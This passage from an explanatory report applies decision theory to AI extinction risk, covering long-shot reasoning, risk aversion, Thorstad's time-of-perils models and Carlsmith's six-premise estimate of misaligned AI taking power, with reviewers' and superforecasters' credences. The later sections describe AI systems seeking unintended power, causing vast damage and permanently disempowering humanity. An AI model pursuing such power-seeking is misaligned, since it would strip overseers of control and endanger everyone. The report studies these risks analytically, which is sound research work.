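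The rule needs to refer to credence because physics is strange and unsettled. Suppose you give equal credence to two theories, and one implies that switching on a device in your garage would destroy the world. If you could ignore whatever seemed far-fetched on average across the two theories, the rule might permit you to switch it on.

Under Kaczmarek's rule, the donor must count the one-in-a-million reduction in risk in full if they take seriously the models on which AI could kill everyone and the project could help prevent it. Someone who regards superhuman AI as fantasy may ignore that reduction. The rule therefore can't settle what people may ignore when they disagree about AI.

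### Putting a ceiling on value

A second way to resist long shots is to deny that any outcome can be worth more than a fixed amount. Suppose each death counts equally up to a ceiling, and deaths beyond it make things no worse. The cut in extinction risk is then worth one millionth of the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million deaths, the cut is worth one life, and the donor should save the 1,000. The cut is the better choice only if the ceiling is above one billion deaths. A donor who saves the 1,000 for this reason must therefore believe that killing all eight billion people would be no worse than killing one billion.

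Capping the badness of outcomes has ugly consequences. Suppose a disaster is about to kill a billion people, and there is a gamble with a 1% chance of saving them all and a 99% chance of killing everyone on Earth. If the cap is set at a billion deaths, the gamble is better, because killing everyone counts as no worse than letting the billion die. Beckstead and Thomas make the general point that bounded utility requires extreme risk-seeking when things are near the worst they can be, and extreme caution when they are near the best.

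A low ceiling also goes against the interests of the people affected. If nobody knows who the 1,000 are, the sure rescue lowers each living person's risk of death by one in eight million. The cut lowers it by one in a million, which is eight times as much. By Kowalczyk's reasoning about the two islands, all eight billion people should want the donor to choose the cut.

Utility can instead rise more and more slowly towards a ceiling without ever reaching it, so that every life still counts for something. Economists often use a curve like this for income. But if the curve describes how good the whole world is, it may favour a small cut in extinction risk over saving a few lives for certain. Suppose that an extra life in a world of eight billion adds a hundredth as much utility as the average life. Saving 1,000 people is then worth ten average lives if humanity survives, and nothing if extinction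 kills them along with everyone else. The cut in extinction risk is still worth 8,000 average lives, since it raises the chance of having the whole eight billion. Tarsney concludes more generally that if we are likely to have a very good future anyway, someone with bounded utility may prefer even a tiny reduction in extinction risk to a sure improvement.

The effect of a ceiling depends on what it limits. A limit on how bad a disaster can be favours the 1,000 lives, but a limit on how good the world can be may have the opposite effect.

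### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher called Sheila who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She is certain to see 49 new species at one reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. Expected utility favours the second reserve, 50 to 49, yet choosing the first seems quite reasonable. A curved utility function can't explain that choice, because each new species adds the same utility.

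The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory explains it by changing the weights on probabilities. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, ranks an act's possible utilities from worst to best, u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and treats each step up as a possible bonus:

REU = u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility, and r is a function that turns each probability into a weight. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability. In Buchak's example, a trip to the beach has a utility of 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm and 6 in hot, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its expected utility is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. With r(p) = p², its REU is 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

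In the donor's case, suppose the world is worth eight billion lives if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. At a survival probability of 0.9, its risk-weighted value is 0.81 × 8 billion. The cut in risk raises the probability to 0.900001 and the weight to about 0.8100018. That increase is worth 14,400 lives, nearly twice its value under expected utility. The sure rescue is still worth 1,000, because it adds 1,000 to every outcome. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for preventing extinction, as most people would expect.

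This depends on the starting risk of extinction. With the same weighting, reducing that risk by one in a million is worth more than 8,000 lives only if the risk starts below 50%. If it started at 60%, the reduction would be worth 6,400 lives.

A donor could instead apply the formula to the difference the donation makes. The donation probably makes no difference, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people. Squaring that probability gives a weight of one in a trillion, so the donation is worth eight thousandths of a life.

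| Rule | 1,000 lives for certain | One-in-a-million cut in a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| r(p) = p², applied to the state of the world | 1,000 | 14,400 |
| r(p) = p², applied to the difference made | 1,000 | 0.008 |

The last two rows use the same weighting and the same facts but differ by a factor of 1.8 million. People who call themselves risk-averse and therefore prefer malaria nets to extinction prevention usually mean the kind of risk aversion in the last row. Greaves told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that working on extinction risk would be a really bad idea if you want to be certain of making a difference.

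In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that someone who simply wants the world to go better cannot have this kind of risk aversion. One of their examples involves a fair coin and two acts. The numbers are units of goodness, and this report supplies the size of one small bonus.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| First act | 20 | 10 |
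| Second act | 10 | 21 |

The first act gives an even chance of 10 or 20, and the second an even chance of 10 or 21, so the second is better for the world. But the first act makes a difference of 10 however the coin lands, while the second makes a difference of either 0 or 21. With r(p) = p², the first difference is worth 10 and the second 5.25. A donor who dislikes risk in the difference they make will therefore choose the act that is worse for the world.

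Groups of such people can do even worse. In another example, Rio and Renzo can each save two lives for certain while causing a slight harm, or take a risk that saves either four lives or none. The risks are linked so that if both take them, exactly one will succeed. Each chooses the safe act to be sure of helping, so together they save four lives but cause the harm twice. If both had taken the risk, they would certainly have saved four lives and caused no harm.

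Something similar could happen with extinction. If the effects add up, 100,000 donors who each reduce the probability of extinction by one in a million could together eliminate the 10% risk, saving 800 million lives in expectation. If they all chose the sure rescue instead, they would save 100 million. Yet each donor, looking only at their own contribution, would see a choice between saving 1,000 lives and achieving almost nothing.

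A forum post, *Better difference-making views*, proposes some repairs. One is to sort each act's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with doing nothing. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, the first act 10 and 20, and the second 10 and 21, so the second act now makes the bigger difference. This removes the clearest mistake, but Rio and Renzo would each still choose the safe act. Greaves and colleagues also leave open whether people may have reasons other than benevolence to make a difference themselves, such as wanting a more meaningful life. That seems a fair reason to choose a career whose results one can see, but a weak one for deciding how a government should spend public money.

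### What else is uncertain about the world

The example has so far left out everything the donor can't affect. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that many of these rules agree with expected value once we include it. Nobody knows how many people and animals have ever lived, or even whether their lives were good on the whole. If we care about the total value of everything that ever happens, as in Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley, we are hugely uncertain about that total.

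Wilkinson's reasoning then applies to the donor. The cut in extinction risk has a one-in-a-million chance of working, but if it works, it can make up a shortfall eight million times as large as the sure rescue can. If our uncertainty is spread widely enough, the cut is about eight times as likely to lift the total past any given target. It then stochastically dominates the sure rescue, so any rule that respects stochastic dominance must favour it. Buchak's rule respects stochastic dominance when it applies to the state of the world and r always rises with p. Bounded utility does too, if better outcomes always have higher utility.

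A plausible amount of uncertainty can be enough. A long shot dominates roughly when its probability is higher than the number of lives the safe option saves divided by the spread of the uncertainty, which Tarsney measures from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The rule also requires that extreme totals not be too unlikely. For the donor's choice, a spread of about a billion lives is enough, and Tarsney estimates that uncertainty about past lives on Earth alone comes to billions. But with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, the spread would have to be about a quadrillion lives. So the argument supports moderately long shots without supporting every Pascal's mugging. It doesn't apply to someone who cares only about the people now alive, since the value of past lives doesn't enter their total.

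### Could risk aversion favour extinction?

Extinction was the worst possible outcome in the donor's choice. Pettigrew then considers a worse possibility, in which humanity survives for a billion years with most people in constant misery, perhaps enslaved by a small oligarchy. The model has four futures, with utility measured in years of extremely happy life.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
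| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or to one that works for a peaceful end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion. Since a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, giving to the first charity adds about a billion happy years in expectation.

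But with r(p) = p², the happy future gets a weight of one in ten billion. The miserable future gets about two in ten million, 2,000 times as much, because it is the worst outcome. Hastening extinction then improves the risk-weighted total most, because it makes long futures of every kind less likely. Pettigrew finds that the ranking reverses once r(p) is p to a power above 1.5. A person with r(p) = p¹·⁵ would accept 35 birds for certain instead of an even chance of 100, which is not an extreme attitude.

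Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should take account of those who do. If the leader of eight roped climbers can't consult the rest before a dangerous stretch, but knows that three of them would rather turn back, it seems right to turn back. If people choosing for others should give extra weight to the cautious, then perhaps everyone should support the charity that hastens extinction. Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion, and expects many readers to decide that something is wrong with the values or the ethics he started from.

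Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that the leader should turn back for a simpler reason, which is to avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent. Nobody thinks it wrong to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even though the friend might be cautious. They also point out that our choices affect who will exist and how those people feel about risk. Suppose a child born to you now would be cautious and face an uncertain life, while one born in ten years would love risk and have a safe but ordinary life. If you must follow the attitudes of the child you have, then in either case you should have chosen the other.

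The most practical objection to hastening extinction is that we can work on preventing the miserable future directly, for instance by guarding against permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from misery to a good or middling future is always better than shifting it to extinction. Hastening extinction might even make misery more likely. People won't voluntarily stop having children, so anyone determined to end humanity would probably need something like engineered diseases or nuclear war, which might leave survivors in a terrible state.

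These replies don't undermine Pettigrew's arithmetic, which shows that risk aversion supports preventing extinction only if extinction is close to the worst thing that could happen. It probably is for someone who counts only people now alive. But if someone counts a billion years of future lives, a small chance that those lives will be miserable can mean that risk aversion no longer supports preventing extinction. An AI project that makes extinction less likely but dictatorship more likely could then do harm.

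### When nobody can settle on a probability

All these rules assume that the donor knows the risk is 10%. But experts might give figures from 1% to 50%, and the donor might have no good reason to choose one of them or to average them. Decision theorists call this ambiguity. One response is maxmin expected utility, in which the donor calculates each act's expected utility under every probability in the set and chooses the act whose lowest result is highest.

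Value(A) = the minimum of EU(A) over all probabilities in the set

In Buchak's beach example, if disagreeing forecasts put the trip's expected utility between 3.3 and 4.7, a person with the greatest possible aversion to ambiguity will value the trip at 3.3. Less cautious people can use a weighted average of the lowest and highest figures.

Now suppose the project removes one part in 100,000 of the extinction risk, which is a reduction of one in a million if the risk is 10%. It saves 800 lives in expectation if the risk is 1%, and 40,000 if it is 50%. A donor who applies maxmin to the difference made will use the lowest figure, 800, and choose the sure rescue of 1,000 people. A donor who applies it to the state of the world will consider the worst case, a 50% risk, and choose the project because it then saves 40,000 lives in expectation. As with risk, a donor who is cautious about the state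 of the world makes the opposite choice from one who is cautious about their own contribution.

The precautionary principle is a looser form of the same idea. Roughly, we should guard against a grave threat even before we have proof of it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits a strong version of the principle to cases that meet conditions adapted from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose otherwise. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, which rules out Pascal's mugger. AI plausibly poses a realistic threat for which we have no reliable probabilities. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what AI could add to medicine.

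The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more fundamentally that precautions have risks of their own, so a principle that forbids every serious risk also forbids the precautions and leaves us no permissible option. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. The donor faces this problem, because choosing not to reduce the risk of extinction is dangerous, and reducing it means leaving 1,000 people to die.

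Delaying AI is a harder case, since extinction is possible whether we delay or not. A rule that looks only at the worst possible outcome therefore ranks the two options equally. Gardiner's conditions don't help much either, because they assume that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome. Maxmin can rank the options, but only if we have a range of probabilities for each. Suppose, for illustration, that going ahead carries an extinction risk of between 1% and 20%, while a delay would halve both figures but lead to 50 million deaths because cures come later. The worst expected loss is 1.6 billion lives if we go ahead and about 850 million if we delay, so under maxmin we should delay. But if a delay might let a reckless developer take the lead, the top of its range could be 25% instead of 10%. Its worst expected loss would then be more than two billion lives, and we should go ahead.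 The recommendation changes even if everyone agrees that the reckless developer probably won't take the lead, because maxmin uses the worst estimate in the range, however doubtful it is.

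## How much the future is worth

Most of the calculations so far have counted human extinction as about eight billion deaths. But extinction would also mean that nobody is born afterwards. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody, and argued that the second would be many times worse, though it would kill only another 1% of humanity. If future lives count, the loss L depends on how many there would have been.

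### Counting future lives

Bostrom's lowest estimate, 10¹⁶ lives, assumes that humanity stays on Earth. His higher estimates assume that our descendants spread through space and live as software. In 2003 he estimated that machinery powered by an average star could run simulated minds equivalent to 10²⁵ happy human lives at any one time. His 2013 paper gives a figure of 10⁵² lives.

Even by the lowest count of future lives, lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation, more than almost any other project could.

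This multiplication assumes that if we avoid extinction now, we get all 10¹⁶ lives. On Bostrom's assumptions, reaching that total would take ten million centuries. If each century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would have about one chance in 70,000 of surviving the first fifty.

### Why the level of risk cancels out

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out what follows if the danger continues. In the simplest version, each century is worth v if humanity survives it, each carries the same extinction risk r, and extinction ends all value. The expected value of the future is then

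v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth of human life. At 0.1% it is 999.

Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If we do survive it, we get this century's v plus the expected value of everything after it, which comes to v/r in total. So

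Gain = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The r cancels because, although a higher risk means the same proportional cut removes more percentage points, the higher risk also shortens the future we save.

| Risk in every century | Size of a 10% cut | Expected future if we survive this century | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
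| 0.2% | 0.02 percentage points | 500 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

A tenth of a century is still worth a billion lives if ten billion people live in a century, so a programme that could deliver it would be worth funding at almost any price. But the gain can never exceed one century, and it shrinks in proportion to f. Removing a trillionth of the risk would be worth about a hundredth of a life, so a donor could easily do more good by helping a few poor people.

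Reducing risk by a given number of percentage points is worth less when the standing risk is higher. If the risk is 20% in every century, Gowers's reduction of 0.1 percentage points adds 0.005 centuries to the expected future, or about 50 million lives, roughly six times the figure he reached by counting only people now alive. If the risk is 0.2%, the same reduction adds half a century, or five billion lives. The level of risk made no difference when we counted only the present population, but it matters here because it determines how much future there is to save.

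Thorstad tries several more generous assumptions. If each century is better than the last, so that the hundredth from now is worth 100² times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 4.5 of our centuries at a standing risk of 20%, and almost 50,000 at 0.2%. If value did not grow but we could cut the risk by 10% in every century, the gain at a standing risk of 20% would be just over half a century. Even a 90% cut in every century would add only 45 centuries. These results don't rely on discounting future people or rejecting expected utility, so someone who accepts Bostrom's ethics can't dismiss them on those grounds.

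### The time of perils

The simple model uses the same number for the risk of extinction this century and the risk in each later century. A higher risk this century makes a proportional cut in that risk more valuable, because there is more risk to remove, while a higher risk in later centuries makes the cut less valuable. Someone who thinks extinction is likely soon can therefore value prevention very highly only if they also expect later centuries to be much safer.

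This view is called the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it. The expected value of the later centuries is then 999v if we reach them. Cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of surviving it by 0.02, which is worth 0.02 × (v + 999v) = 20v, or twenty centuries. This is 200 times the tenth of a century that the same action gained in the earlier example.

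Thorstad also varies how long the danger lasts. The table gives the gain, in centuries, from a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

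If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend but could expect a long life after that, you would spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted all year, you would almost certainly die even if you made today safe, so it would make more sense to enjoy the time you had.

The hypothesis can affect the answer even if we aren't sure of it. Suppose you give 1% credence to the case worth twenty centuries, and otherwise expect a 20% risk for ever. The gain is then 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.3 centuries, three times what it would be without that 1%. If the later risk in the optimistic case were 0.01%, the gain would be about 2.1 centuries. A sceptic therefore has to be very confident that the danger won't pass, though a believer still needs some reason to expect that it will.

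Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, hopes for something similar. People might learn to think further ahead, or governments might come to act for humanity as a whole. Thorstad replies that these changes look too small to reduce the risk from 20% to 0.1%, a factor of 200. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would have reason to protect at most twenty times as many people as each of their governments does now.

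Growing wealth is a better reason for optimism. In a growth model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020, the risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they devote more labour and research to safety. Under a range of conditions, the best allocation eventually drives risk towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

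Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments but doubts that it covers the relevant dangers. Advances in machine learning and biology create the risks that worry pessimists most, and those advances could continue even if consumption stopped growing. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also send one towards it. And the model describes what a society ought to spend, but each country would prefer to let the others pay.

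Settling other planets would protect us well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about one in 10,000 over the next century. A colony on Mars would probably not be safe from a hostile superintelligence that had taken control of Earth. Colonies many light years apart might be safer, but it would probably take millennia to establish them, and with a 20% risk per century we would be unlikely to get that far.

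There is also a general reason to expect risk to rise, contrary to the time of perils hypothesis. If risk is high now because technology has become more powerful, it may keep rising as technology grows more powerful.

### Would aligned AI lower the risk?

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that is probably most important in the case of AI, which is that a superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. If it did what people intended, it might find cures for engineered diseases, enforce treaties against dangerous weapons and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk? (2022)* argues that such a system could reduce most other existential risks, including those from synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Delaying it would give researchers more time to make it safe but leave humanity exposed to those other risks for longer. On this account,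 delay tends to help if AI is a large part of the total risk and to do harm if it is a small part.

People who worry about AI have one reason to believe in a time of perils that doesn't apply to people who worry only about bioweapons. They think the danger is high because a superintelligence may arrive soon, and that same superintelligence could end the danger if it turned out well. Building the first superintelligence is also a one-time event, unlike a risk that returns every century.

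But "aligned" may mean only that the system obeys whoever controls it. The researcher Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. An obedient system could help a terrorist design a virus. On that view, solving alignment would remove one source of risk but might increase another. Nielsen also thinks much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

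A single AI system or government could prevent such misuse by controlling everyone else. But a power strong enough to keep risk at 0.1% for a thousand centuries could also keep a dictatorship in place for as long. In that case, a lower r would come with a much lower, possibly negative, v. So the argument for a time of perils requires that AI is aligned, misuse is contained, and whoever is in control is reasonably good. All three could happen, and a credence of a few per cent in the combination is enough to change Thorstad's result, but not enough to justify multiplying every reduction in risk by 10¹⁶ lives.

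### How long the effects last

Thorstad's model asks how long humanity survives. A related question is how long anything we do now will continue to make a difference. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests whether the size of the far future makes up for how hard it is to influence predictably. (Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future.)

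The test compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health programmes in poor countries, which would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, equivalent to saving some 333 lives. The other is research that slightly raises the chance of humanity surviving the next thousand years. Tarsney deliberately assumes a tiny effect. If everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. The $1 million buys its share of that labour, which raises the chance by two in 10¹⁴.

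Suppose the research does make the difference between survival and extinction. Something may later cancel the effect. The civilisation it saved might be destroyed by another catastrophe, or another intelligent species might have evolved to replace us if we had died out. Tarsney assumes that such events occur at some constant average rate per year. If humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life annually, the expected benefit is roughly

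2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ × (average number of years before the effect is cancelled)

To match the 10,000 healthy years from public health, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on average. If humanity instead begins to settle other stars in a thousand years, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, the population grows so fast that about 7,400 years is enough.

A risk of 0.1% per century, which gave such a good result under the time of perils, means an average wait of about 100,000 years for the next catastrophe. That wait easily passes Tarsney's test if people spread to other stars, but falls short by a factor of about 800 if they stay on Earth. An astronomically large future therefore depends on space settlement as well as safety, at least when our influence is this small.

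The result is just as sensitive to the size of the effect. In the earlier made-up example of a $1 billion programme, each $1 million lowered extinction risk by one in a million, which is 50 million times Tarsney's figure. At that rate, the research would be the better choice even if we ignored the future.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. Suppose we give a one-in-a-thousand chance to space settlement and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events occur at most once in a million years. The research then has at least 47 times the expected value of the health programmes. But almost all of this value comes from a scenario given a one-in-a-million chance, multiplied by the two-in-10¹⁴ chance that the research makes a difference. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds if we just maximise expected value, but may depend on accepting fanaticism. One reviewer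 of the paper suggested probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for some of the more optimistic assumptions about space. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident, though no data could settle the matter.

The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that preventing extinction may mostly lead to worlds only slightly better than extinction, and leave the chance of an astronomically good future almost unchanged. This is plausible if a world that narrowly escapes one disaster tends to be badly run and likely to meet another, but less plausible if it escaped by fixing the cause of the danger, for example by finding a reliable method for aligning AI.

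Other ways of saving lives can affect the distant future too. Using standard population models, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) conclude in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that the loss of all future generations does not by itself give preventing extinction priority. Suppose each generation is a fixed multiple of the one before. Saving 1,000 of the eight billion people now alive then increases every future generation by one part in eight million, because their descendants are added too. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk increases the expected size of every future generation by one part in a million. The cut is eight times as good however long the future lasts, the same ratio as when we count only people now alive. Extinction regains its special importance if populations recover from smaller losses, for instance because land or resources limit their size.

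### The paradox of doom

Thorstad's argument is about what prevention is worth. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude that believing in extinction risk would make people less willing to invest in prevention.

In their model, humanity goes extinct in each period with probability M, and otherwise each person dies with probability m. A selfish person weights a benefit t periods away by (1 − M)ᵗ(1 − m)ᵗ, the chance of being alive to enjoy it. Someone who cares equally about their descendants is less concerned about their own death, because their descendants can still enjoy the benefit. If births replace deaths, the weight becomes (1 − M)ᵗ, so only the risk of extinction reduces it.

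People discount the future according to the extinction risk they believe in, whether or not they are right. If someone raises their estimate of that risk from 0.1% to 1% a year, the weight they give to a benefit fifty years away falls from 95% to 61%. Prevention usually costs money now and brings its benefits later, so Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat weakens the incentive to prevent it.

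As in Thorstad's model, a higher risk makes it less likely that anyone will be around to benefit. But Growiec and Prettner calculate how much people discount the future and don't model the decision to pay for prevention. If we add that decision, with a constant population and the same utility u in every period, cutting the next period's risk by a fraction f is worth fM × u/M = fu. M cancels, just as r did, so fear of extinction doesn't weaken the case for an immediate proportional cut. It does weaken the case for cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points, and for research that takes decades to have any effect, because humanity may not last that long.

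The model also assumes that M stays constant. If people expected a 1% annual risk for only ten years and 0.1% after that, they would give a benefit fifty years away a weight of about 87%. Believing in a time of perils therefore makes people more patient and prevention more valuable.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a particular measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities, would lower the risk, they can support it and lower their estimate of M at the same time. On this theory, a campaign that persuades people only that p(doom) is high could make them care less about the future, while evidence that a particular measure works could make them care more. Growiec and Prettner derive this from assumptions about rational choice and don't test whether people who become more worried about AI save or invest less.

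## Arguments for AI catastrophe broken into premises

Every calculation so far has needed a probability of catastrophe, and most of these probabilities have been either someone's overall judgment or made up for illustration. Decomposition is a more systematic way to estimate one. An assessor lists the steps that would have to happen for AI to cause the catastrophe, estimates how likely each is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

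### Six premises and a 5% estimate

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would help those plans. He calls such a system misaligned if flaws in its objectives lead it to seek power that nobody intended it to have.

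| By 2070 | Carlsmith's credence in 2021 | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
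| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each credence after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's main doubt about the second was that specialised tools might do most of the work we want from AI without planning anything. On the third, he expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many faults before deployment. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than the outcome in the fifth. Governments might respond to a disaster of that size with bans or international agreements, and Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that humanity would keep control.

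In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six figures in the report unchanged, so they are one person's estimates from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

The result is very sensitive to small changes in the credences. If we lower every credence by ten percentage points, the product falls to about 1.6%. If we raise each by ten points, capping the last at 100%, it rises to about 12.7%, nearly eight times as high. Few people could say confidently whether their credence in the fourth premise was 55% or 75%. When Carlsmith tried the lowest and highest figures he found reasonable, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A simulation that drew each credence from a range narrowed the spread a little, but it missed some of the connections between premises.

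Breaking the argument into premises also makes it easier to see how to reduce the risk. An action that lowers one premise's probability by a tenth, without changing the others, lowers the overall probability by a tenth. With the 2021 figures, cutting the third premise from 40% to 36% would reduce the risk by about half a percentage point. That is five times the reduction Gowers supposed, though Gowers considered only extinction.

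### Where reviewers disagree

Twelve reviewers of the report gave overall estimates. The lowest, 0.00002%, or about one in five million, came from David Thorstad, whose model of recurring extinction risk appeared earlier. The highest, 77%, came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares wrote that he thought this figure was probably too low. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said 65%, while the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both said 2%.

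In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, to rate the same premises. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's views and revised their figures. The table gives their final medians, with all credences in per cent.

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Lasting loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
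|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | None given | 2 |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | Over 77 |

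Thorstad gave powerful AI a higher chance of arriving than Carlsmith did. Most of the gap between their final estimates comes from the third premise, where Thorstad's credence is 400 times lower, and the fifth, where it is 80 times lower. Even so, one in five million is far higher than the odds in a Pascal's mugging. If the catastrophe killed everyone now alive, that probability would mean 1,600 expected deaths.

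Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both estimate 2%, but for almost opposite reasons, which a survey asking only for an overall number would miss. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070 but thought a trillion-dollar disaster nearly certain if the first three premises held. The anonymous reviewer expected people to build the systems but avoid the disaster. If both learned that the systems were feasible, Wallace's estimate should rise to about 17%, but the reviewer's to only about 2.5%.

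The superforecasters' credences in the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their credences in the last three multiply to only 0.5%, against his 25%. So they thought it quite likely that companies would be tempted to deploy dangerous systems, but very unlikely that this would end in a lasting catastrophe. Carlsmith has not moved far towards their figures, partly because he regards the sixth premise as more a question of ethics than of forecasting. The wording of the premises also seems to have affected the superforecasters' answers. They put only 40% on artificial general intelligence by 2070, half their credence in the first premise, and it is not obvious that the two definitions differ enough to explain the gap.

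Much of the disagreement about the fourth and fifth premises concerns whether people learn from near misses. Soares points out that COVID-19 cost the world about $10 trillion and did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also expects few warnings from AI, because a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be nearly able to kill everyone. Carlsmith replies that the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did far less damage than COVID-19 but provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, he would expect research bans and even threats of war against countries that ignored them.

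People outside this small group seem to divide similarly. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but differ on how fast it will improve and whether we could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to fill in at least one unstated premise for most of the conclusions. Still, the result suggests that the fifth premise would be a better subject for research than people's values.

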